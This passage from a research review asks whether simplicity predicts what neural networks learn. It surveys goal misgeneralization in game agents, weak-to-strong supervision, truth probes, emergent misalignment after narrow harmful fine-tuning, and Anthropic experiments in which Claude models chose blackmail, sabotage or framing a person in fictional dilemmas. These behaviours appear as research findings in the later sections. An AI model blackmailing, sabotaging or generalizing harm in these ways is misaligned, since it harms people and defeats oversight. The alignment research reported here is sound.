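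The method also requires knowing the candidate solutions in advance and being able to train a network on each one separately. Colour and shape are easy to separate because the researchers added the colour themselves, but few real tasks come with a list of candidates. Compute is another obstacle because every point on the curve requires training a network from scratch, which is why Marty and colleagues used small images and a network with only two hidden layers of 256 units.

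### Features that are easy to extract

In an earlier test, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why pretrained language models often rely on crude clues even though researchers can recover much better information from the models' internal activity. They proposed that two things determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses: how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining, and how often the competing feature gives the wrong answer in the fine-tuning data.

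They measured the first with a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which applies prequential coding to a classifier that learns to detect a single feature. If t is the target feature, which always gives the right label, and s is a spurious one that usually accompanies it, the relative extractability of the target is

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the target is the easier of the two to detect.

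They first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned to rely on the target once 0.1 per cent of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network failed to do so even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

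The measured description length was about 398,000 bits for the rule "the first and last numbers are equal" and 370 bits for the presence of a 2, though a programmer could write either rule in one line. Sending all the labels without a model would take 200,000 bits. The first rule took nearly twice that because networks trained on the early examples made confident mistakes about the later ones. So a rule with a very short program can have a very large description length by this measure if the network is bad at learning it.

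Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In some of the 20 datasets, the target feature was subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples (sentences with the spurious feature but not the target) that the model needed to become almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was clearly easier to extract than the spurious feature, models used the target even if the two always occurred together in training.

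These correlations are much weaker than 0.976, but the test was also harder, because the models had learned their features from ordinary text and the researchers predicted the models' behaviour from a single ratio. Lovering and colleagues note that they hadn't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on a related task that makes one feature easier to extract, then seeing whether the model's later choices change.

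*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies train assistants. GPT-2 earned reward for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature and in a negative tone if it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after it.

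| Relative extractability of the target | Counterexamples needed before the model stopped following the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| 5.64 | none |
| 0.65 | 1 per cent of prompts |
| 0.57 | 5 per cent |
| 0.19 | 50 per cent |

This is the same pattern that Lovering and colleagues found, though it comes from a handful of tasks, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy. With as many counterexamples as in the last row, however, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would be a third rule that uses neither feature.

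Other researchers have used the same measure to study social bias. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites work in which the extractability of gender from a language model predicted gender bias in how the model classified biographies and worked out whom a pronoun referred to. But extractability after fine-tuning can be a misleading sign of what a model uses. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods meant to stop a model from relying on a bias can make that bias easier to extract from its internal activity. The probe is therefore more useful for predicting before fine-tuning what the model will use than for checking afterwards. Even then, the prediction covers only the fine-tuning task, and fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour far beyond that task.

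### Lengths worked out without training a network

A stronger test of simplicity would measure the length of each candidate without training any network on it. Two studies have done this, both with some success.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained Transformers on several tasks, including one with balls and urns. Each training sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. It can memorise the contents of all D urns and work out which one is being drawn from, or it can use a general rule that assumes any mixture of colours is possible and predicts from the balls seen so far. The memorising solution predicts better on the training urns, but its description grows with D, and it fails on new urns.

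The researchers wrote code for both solutions, ran several compression programs on the code and its stored data, and took the smallest file as the description length K. They then gave the log odds that the network memorises after N training steps as

γ N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in loss, and K_M and K_G are the lengths of the memorising and general solutions. Early in training the second term dominates, which favours the general solution. The first term grows with N and can eventually outweigh the second, so a network may generalise well for a while and then stop. The evidence builds up more slowly than in the method of Marty and colleagues, where it grows in proportion to N. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the number of steps before the switch.

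With only α, β and γ fitted to the networks' behaviour, the formula predicted their outputs very well throughout training, including under conditions not used for fitting. It explained 97 per cent of the variance on a linear regression task, and its rank correlation with the networks' outputs on the urn task was 0.97. (An earlier account based on the learning coefficient λ gave odds of a similar form, but only qualitative predictions.) However, the best value of β fell as the networks got wider, so wider networks penalised complexity less. File sizes predicted how the balance shifts as D grows, but researchers had to experiment on each kind of network to find how many training steps would offset a given difference in size.

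Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared grammars. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra", and not with "yaks", the most recent noun. The researchers trained Transformers only on sentences for which both rules give the same verb, then tested them on sentences for which the rules differ. They also wrote out grammars for each rule and scored them by a simplicity prior combined with how well they fit the training sentences. Scores nearer zero are better:

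| Grammar | 120 sentence patterns | 12 sentence patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (verb agrees with subject) | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear (verb agrees with last noun) | −1,235 | −220 |
| Any word type may follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |
| List of memorised patterns | −5,141 | −311 |

Transformers trained on the 120 patterns followed the hierarchical rule almost every time. Those trained on the 12 patterns chose the hierarchically correct verb about half the time, which fits with the third grammar having the shortest length for that dataset. If the researchers had compared only the first two grammars, they would have predicted the hierarchical rule for both datasets and been wrong about the 12 patterns. So a prediction can fail because the comparison leaves out a grammar, even if the lengths of the others are correct.

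Two datasets are a small sample, and Ahuja and colleagues present the link as a correlation. Their other experiments show that the training objective also affects which solution is learned. On a task that turns statements into questions, Transformers trained to predict every word of the text eventually followed the hierarchical rule, but those trained only on the answers often did not. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler account of whole sentences, though a linear rule may be simpler for picking a single word. The shortest solution therefore depends on how much the network is trained to predict.

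They also found that a network can hold two solutions at once. Partway through training, one network gave the hierarchical answer to 30 per cent of the test questions. Removing some of its parts left a smaller network that always gave the hierarchical answer, and removing others left one that never did. The researchers could find both smaller networks through most of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule. A simplicity measure could therefore correctly predict which rule a network follows without predicting every rule it contains.

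### Perfect networks that training makes worse

If trained networks were good compressors in general, a network that already had the shortest solution should keep it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested this with small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next. For each of six artificial languages, they started with a "golden" network that gave exactly the right probabilities, then kept optimising it under different objectives.

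One objective was description length, the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the training strings. The code for a network lists its units and connections and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10, but 0.02234 takes more because it is 1,117/50,000. The other objectives were prediction error alone and prediction error plus one of two standard penalties on weight size, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) or L2 (the sum of their squares).

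Description length in this code doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can't minimise it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a genetic algorithm instead, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score best. The table shows how far the selected network's error on test strings was above the theoretical minimum, in per cent:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
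|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Networks trained with the standard objectives overfitted the training sample. On strings with two kinds of brackets, the L2 network's error was 5.9 per cent below the theoretical optimum in training and 21.3 per cent above it in testing. The description-length objective mostly kept the golden networks or replaced them with shorter ones that did almost as well. It cut the network for the English fragment from 870 bits to 414, though the shorter network gave some valid symbol a probability of zero. When the researchers fixed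 the network's structure and allowed only the weights to change, the description-length objective stayed within 0.8 per cent of the optimum on every task, while the error with the L2 penalty reached 39.3 per cent on English.

Every run began with a perfect network in the population, so these experiments don't show that a search would find one. The parity networks that Shaw and colleagues trained from random weights never reached a perfect solution.

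The experiment closest to ordinary training used gradient descent on the three languages where this was possible. The networks again moved away from the golden solution under every standard objective. With no penalty, the test error rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. With L1 or L2, it ended between 0.3 and 5.0 per cent above the optimum. The researchers tried only one strength for each penalty, and a weaker one might have raised the error less.

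The description lengths grew far more than the errors. For one kind of brackets, the network's description grew from 148 bits to about 4,900. Much of that increase probably comes from how the weights are encoded, since a weight that moves from 1 to 1.0003 takes many more bits to write as a fraction but hardly changes what the network does. Prequential coding doesn't encode the weights, so such a change would affect its result only if it changed the predictions.

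This helps explain how networks can look like near-perfect compressors in one study and poor ones in another. Marty and colleagues measured length by how fast a network learns, and predicted what similar networks would learn. Abudy and colleagues measured length with a code they chose for its intuitive simplicity, and ordinary training doesn't minimise length in that code. Prequential coding wouldn't have helped find the golden networks either. If a network can't learn a rule from examples, its loss curve reflects whatever it learned instead, so prequential coding can't identify a short solution that training never reaches.

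### When the prediction works

The successful forecasts all concern solutions that training can reach and that the researchers could write down or isolate beforehand. In most of them, the solutions also differed greatly in how easily a network learns them or in how well they fit the data. With differences that large, a crude estimate of length is enough. For example, colour and handwriting differ so much that an error of a few dozen bits would hardly move the crossing point.

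The cleaning robot's choice between a rule about the floor and a rule about the camera image has neither of these advantages. Both rules fit every ordinary training example, so their description lengths never cross. The forecast then depends entirely on the difference in length between the rules, which may be as small as 15 bits. Estimates of description length from loss curves are far too noisy to detect a difference that small.

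A few informative examples would change this. Suppose something blocks the lens in one training image out of 10,000, and the label still gives the true state of the floor. A rule that relies on the image then needs about 0.0015 extra bits per example to encode the labels. If that rule is 1,800 bits shorter than the rule that tracks the floor, the two rules' total lengths, including the bits for the labels, become equal at about 1.2 million images, some 120 of them with a blocked lens. If it is only 15 bits shorter, about 10,000 images are enough, including one with a blocked lens. This assumes that the network can find the floor rule and that its input contains other evidence of the floor's state when the lens is blocked.

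No experiment described here tested a choice of that kind. Colour, digit shape, watermarks, the word "review" and the subject of a sentence are all properties of the input. The robust features are more reliable than the shortcuts, but they are not outside the system either. A network that uses the digit's shape and ignores its colour has learned which part of the image to use, but this does not make it any harder to fool with a photograph of a clean floor.

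## What do agents and language models learn when both kinds of solution fit the training data?

Other experiments more closely resemble the cleaning robot's choice between the floor and the camera image. Some used game-playing agents whose training levels didn't show which of two goals was intended, and others used language models that learned from a supervisor who made mistakes. In nearly all of them, the researchers mentioned simplicity only after training, when they explained the result, if they mentioned it at all. Such a result supports a simplicity account only if we wouldn't also have expected it from other explanations, such as what the system already knew or what it learned first.

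### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for taking the coin, which also ended the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

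An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a policy that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it got stuck or killed less often.

A few counterexamples in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it roughly a third as often, and randomizing the coin in more levels reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level even when the training coins were spread evenly over only the last fifth.

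The researchers first suggested that running to the end is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to keep moving right. In their paper, they say more cautiously that this rule appears easier to learn. They add that an agent might also learn a stand-in for the intended goal because the stand-in may give feedback more often. They didn't measure the description length of either rule, or how fast an agent learns each one separately.

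The order in which the agent learns explains the result about as well. Moving right is useful from the first step of every level, but the coin comes into view only near the end. Once an agent reliably runs right, it collects every coin in training, so it gets no extra reward for learning what a coin looks like. This could happen even if "get the coin" had the shorter description.

The agent's network has two outputs: an *actor*, which chooses the next action, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through and kept going every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned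 something like "keep moving right", and the critic something like "being at the wall is good".

So if training picks the simplest goal, it picked two different goals for one agent trained on one set of levels. The explanation can still hold if simplicity is measured separately for each of the agent's outputs. "Keep moving right" is a simple rule for choosing actions, but it isn't an estimate of reward, and the sight of a wall may be the simplest basis for such an estimate. That seems plausible to me, but it is another explanation made after the result was known.

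### Cheese in the corner

The same study trained agents to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the agents still went to the corner. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Evan Hubinger had proposed such a task in 2019 as a possible way to produce this failure. He anticipated the outcome without calculating the length of any rule.

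This result is harder to explain by simple actions. To reach either the corner of the maze or the cheese, an agent has to find a route, which may involve going left or down, so no single action is enough. That leaves only the targets to compare, as with the pointers to the floor and the camera image, and it isn't obvious that "the top right-hand corner" is much simpler than "the cheese".

One reader who raised this objection predicted that a few well-chosen examples should be enough to correct the agent if the two goals differ little in complexity, and that it should take many if they differ a lot. The two-part MDL sum implies the same.

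If anything, the results are weak evidence against the idea that simplicity of action explains both games. In CoinRun, where simple actions should give the wrong rule a big advantage, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough for a large improvement. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually widened the region from size 1 to size 16. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a coin in the middle of a level contradicts "go right", while cheese near the corner leaves "go to the corner" nearly correct. But coins in the last fifth of a level, which are a closer match for cheese near the corner, were also enough to correct the CoinRun agent.

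*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) later examined the maze agent, a network with 3.5 million weights that had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area in the corner. In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went to the corner instead. Like the Transformer that contained both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical rule for grammar, it had learned more than one solution, so a forecast based on only one would have been wrong in some mazes.

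In another version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so it couldn't rely on location. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour is probably easier for a network to extract than shape, as it was in the experiments with coloured digits, but the researchers didn't measure how easy either feature was to learn in the maze.

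A game with keys and chests gives some support to the idea about frequent feedback. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it had learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it earned reward. This explanation relies on frequency in the training data and doesn't require "collect keys" to be the shorter rule.

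They did calculate something close to a description length in one experiment, but for a different purpose. They wanted to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is simply lost. For a path τ through a small grid, they compared

p_agent(τ) = the probability of τ, averaged over the goals an agent might have

p_device(τ) = the probability of τ, averaged over fixed rules without goals

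The negative logarithm of each probability is the number of bits needed to describe the path under that assumption. For an agent that went to where its goal used to be, the path needed about 20 bits assuming the agent had a goal and 43 bits otherwise. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the figures were 104 and 100 bits. The calculation supports the claim that the first agent was pursuing a goal. But it requires a path that the agent has already taken, so it can't be used to predict which goal training will produce.

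The coin, the wall, the corner and the cheese are all part of the game world, and "keep moving right" is a rule about the agent's own movements. None of these agents could tamper with what it saw, and nobody tested whether one would accept a picture of a coin in place of the coin. The games therefore provide no evidence about the choice between distal and proximal reward.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

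Language models trained on flawed answers come closer to the choice between a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, and a human simulator, which reports what a judge would believe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up a version of this at OpenAI in which the judge was a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives an upper limit for its performance. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

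PGR = (student − supervisor) / (upper limit − supervisor)

A student scores 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 if it performs as well as it would have with only correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20 per cent even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50 per cent for the largest students |
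| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to about 40 per cent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | about 10 per cent, and almost never over 20 per cent |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors but also copied many of the supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they share some errors. Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. A student answers 665 of those 700 correctly and copies 180 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes. The student is then right on 785 questions and agrees with its supervisor on 845. If the upper limit is 900 correct answers, the student has recovered 42.5 per cent of the gap between its supervisor and that limit while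 repeating 60 per cent of the supervisor's mistakes.

Students copied more of their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points for predicting preferences and 15 for the language benchmarks, though finding the peak requires correct labels. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

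A simplicity account fits these findings fairly well. The student already has most of the concepts that the correct answers depend on, while a small model's mistakes may have no short description. Suppose, again with invented figures, that describing a rule that copies the mistakes takes 20,000 more bits than describing the correct rule. If the supervisor is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the correct rule needs about 0.88 extra bits per label to record the supervisor's errors. After about 23,000 labels, those extra bits outweigh the 20,000 saved, so a student should learn the correct rule first and later shift towards copying its supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training should produce a perfect imitation.

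They didn't measure any of these lengths, though. They came closest in a set of initial experiments that varied the kind of mistake in the labels. Students generalised better when the mistakes were harder to imitate, as the account would predict, but this difficulty was a judgement about the mistakes rather than a measurement in bits.

Prior knowledge is a strong rival explanation, or perhaps the same explanation in different words. On many of the benchmarks, the largest models did about as well from five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, so the labels may have mainly indicated which task to perform. The most effective method for the language benchmarks also relied on the student's prior knowledge. It added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the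 strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

Theorists have since proposed several other explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more functions than its teacher, it trains under a stronger penalty, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. It adds the number of examples that the teacher labels, and studies its effect in a case where teacher and student can represent exactly the same functions. Another line of work bounds the student's error by how far it departs from its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the bound as

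student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where the misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small only under further assumptions. The student gains by failing to fit its training data, but the bound doesn't explain why it fails on the mistakes in particular. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows for a simplified student that the supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict the gain. Some of a supervisor's errors pass through to the student and others don't, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another.

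At least one of these theories starts from a measure of simplicity. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes work by Wu and Sahai in which both models take the solution with the smallest weight norm that fits their labels exactly. Wu and Sahai proved under what conditions the student generalises in that setting and under what conditions it does no better than guessing. Their result is about an idealised statistical model, not a language model pretrained on much of the internet.

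Burns and colleagues emphasise that their students had never trained to predict what a small language model would say, whereas a student with a human supervisor may already have learned most of what it needs to simulate a human. The favourable results on the language benchmarks may therefore overstate how well students would do under human supervision.

The second concerns the "correct" labels, which in the preference-prediction task are themselves human judgments about which response is better. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict a better judge, so its target would still depend on someone's opinion. Of the three tasks, chess is the clearest case in which the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and there the weakest supervisors' students recovered almost none of the gap.

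In a 2026 follow-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents as the researchers. The student model had 4 billion weights and its supervisor had half a billion, and the data showed which chat responses people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, so some of that figure may reflect fitting the test. Their best method also did well on mathematics and coding problems. When the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

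Two of the agents' methods used an estimate of simplicity before training to decide how much to trust each label. One trained first on the labels the supervisor was confident about, based on the assumption that these have a more compressible structure, and recovered 68 per cent. The other measured how far the student's loss on each example fell during a trial run, much as prequential coding does for a whole dataset. It softened the labels that the student struggled to learn and recovered 62 per cent. Both did far better than the human-tuned methods, which suggests that learnability helps identify wrong labels. But the supervisor's confidence is a very rough proxy for description length, and a method based on finding consistent answers in the student's internal activity recovered 93 per cent.

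### Wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test whether a model that was trained to report something false still computes the truth. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error if it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum counts as true when its first digit is one too high.

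These models' outputs can't show which kind of solution training favors, because the data required correct answers in one context and errors in the other. *Probes*, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were more informative. The researchers trained them only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is always what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

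Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. The best method scored 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the performance of a probe that learned Bob's answers and 1 is the performance of a probe that learned Alice's. When the probes were trained only on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob, the best method scored 0.75. Results varied a good deal by subject, and that method scored only 0.40 on science questions. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether a probe would match Alice's answers or Bob's.

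This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a direct translator, but it doesn't show that probes are biased toward truth as such. The researchers also trained probes on Bob's prompts with Bob's answers and tested them on Alice's. Those probes didn't switch to the model's new output either. Like the first group, they relied on features that stay the same whoever is asking. A probe would then find whatever its training answers consistently track, whether that is the truth or an error.

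Nobody estimated in advance how many bits either probe would need. Mallen and colleagues did propose a way to choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, by taking the earliest one where a probe does nearly as well as it does at the best layer. They proposed this rule after seeing that middle layers generalise better, so it doesn't test a theory. If the models first work out the correct answer and only later change it for Bob, that order would explain the pattern without any appeal to simplicity. Prior knowledge must also have helped, since the models had learned a lot about many of the subjects before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning itself taught them the correct answers for Alice.

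*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiments on recurrent networks, and *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of three benchmarks for finding hidden knowledge. The quirky-model benchmark is still limited because its errors follow rules that fit on one line, whereas a model of a human judge would have to reproduce many different mistakes.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

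Fine-tuning a well-behaved language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called *emergent misalignment*. At least two rules fit the financial examples, "give bad financial advice" and "be harmful in general", and the model often learns something closer to the second.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different route through training would lead to a better solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over the run. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, some restarted, and some cycled up and down. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the training data better also behaved better on other questions,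 and recorded the largest difference in score on a 100-point scale.

With 24 test questions, the difference was as large as 17 points, but most of that seems to have been noise. It fell to about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful topics, and to about 4 with 200 ordinary questions. How well a run fitted the harmful advice was a much better predictor of its behaviour. On the 320 questions, the correlation between a run's training loss and its alignment score was 0.84, so runs that had learned more of the advice tended to be more harmful elsewhere.

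This seems to be weak evidence against order of learning as an explanation. Every run started from the same model, saw the same kind of advice and lasted about 300 steps, and the loss curves ended up close together, so the schedules may not have changed the order in which the model learned anything. There may also be a better-behaved solution that none of these runs came near. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Those measures are the closest this literature has to a simplicity comparison, but the researchers applied them to solutions they had already found, so they explain the preference after the fact rather than predicting it. Zhang and colleagues didn't compute a simplicity measure of their own, but they want to study how sharply the loss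 rises around a solution, which is related to how precisely its weights must be set.

They did find that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning on harmful advice partly predicts how harmful its answers will be afterwards. They recorded this activity as each model read the test questions, and a simple statistical model used it to explain between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness across questions. The statistical model made predictions for questions it hadn't seen, but it first had to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. It might also have worked partly by recognising topics on which any badly behaved model would do harm. In either case, the result suggests that prior knowledge matters, because the predictions depend on how the model already represented each question and don't use the length of a rule.

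How often a behavior appears in pretraining also affects how broadly a model generalizes it after fine-tuning, at least in a small artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained models on made-up tasks that came in a normal and a "misaligned" version, then fine-tuned them on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. For a task that was hard to learn, the ratio of the change in other domains to the change in the original domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 when pretraining included more of the misaligned version. A model may thus learn a broad rule easily because it has trained on many examples of it. We could also describe the rule as having a shorter description given what the model has already learned, but counting examples would have led to the same prediction.

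The effect is also less stable than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this recovery depended largely on a difference in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar and kept the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores can shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that why narrow training generalises so broadly remains an open question. If response length can determine what a model appears to have learned, "harmful in general" may be too simple a description of the rule, and the rule's length would be hard to estimate.

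### Which training carried over

Developers face the reverse problem when they train a model to behave well, because they want a limited set of examples to produce good behaviour everywhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action in 22 per cent of cases on average.

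The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. They also tried training it on conversations in which a user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice.

| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that don't take the bait | 30 | 15% |
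| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last two rows have almost the same score, but the models behaved differently elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model that trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on those audits, with less than a twentieth of the data. Kutasov and colleagues also mention a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. (The two models differ in other ways, so that comparison is less informative than the experiments.)

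A Claude model drafted each response giving advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, as the rate of misaligned behaviour was about 1 per cent with the rewriting step and 19 per cent without it.

Thirty million tokens of good behaviour achieved little at first, perhaps partly because the examples contained little the model didn't already do. It avoided the bait 78 per cent of the time, and the researchers kept only responses that avoided it. If the training dilemmas tempted the model as often as the test did, the decision to avoid the bait carried at most log₂(1/0.78), or about 0.36 bits, per example on average. Responses with careful reasoning differed more from what the model would have written, so the model could learn more from them. This explanation doesn't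 require comparing the lengths of two rules.

Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that, because most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chat, a model acting on its own in a dramatic scenario fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. They also tried changing this background knowledge by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably. This training did not target the test scenarios, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

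They didn't compute a simplicity measure, and they write that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. A simplicity account would have to explain two seemingly conflicting results. Models trained on narrow examples of harmful advice learned to be harmful in general, but models trained on narrow examples of good behaviour in dilemmas learned to pass a test about dilemmas. One could say that a general tendency to do harm has a shorter description than good character for a model that has read about many villains, but it would have been just as easy to call good character the simpler rule if the results had been reversed.

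We can say with more confidence that the same examples don't always favour the same rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, after pretraining but before fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. A measure that scores each rule but ignores what the model has already learned would make the same prediction for both models, and would be wrong about at least one of them.
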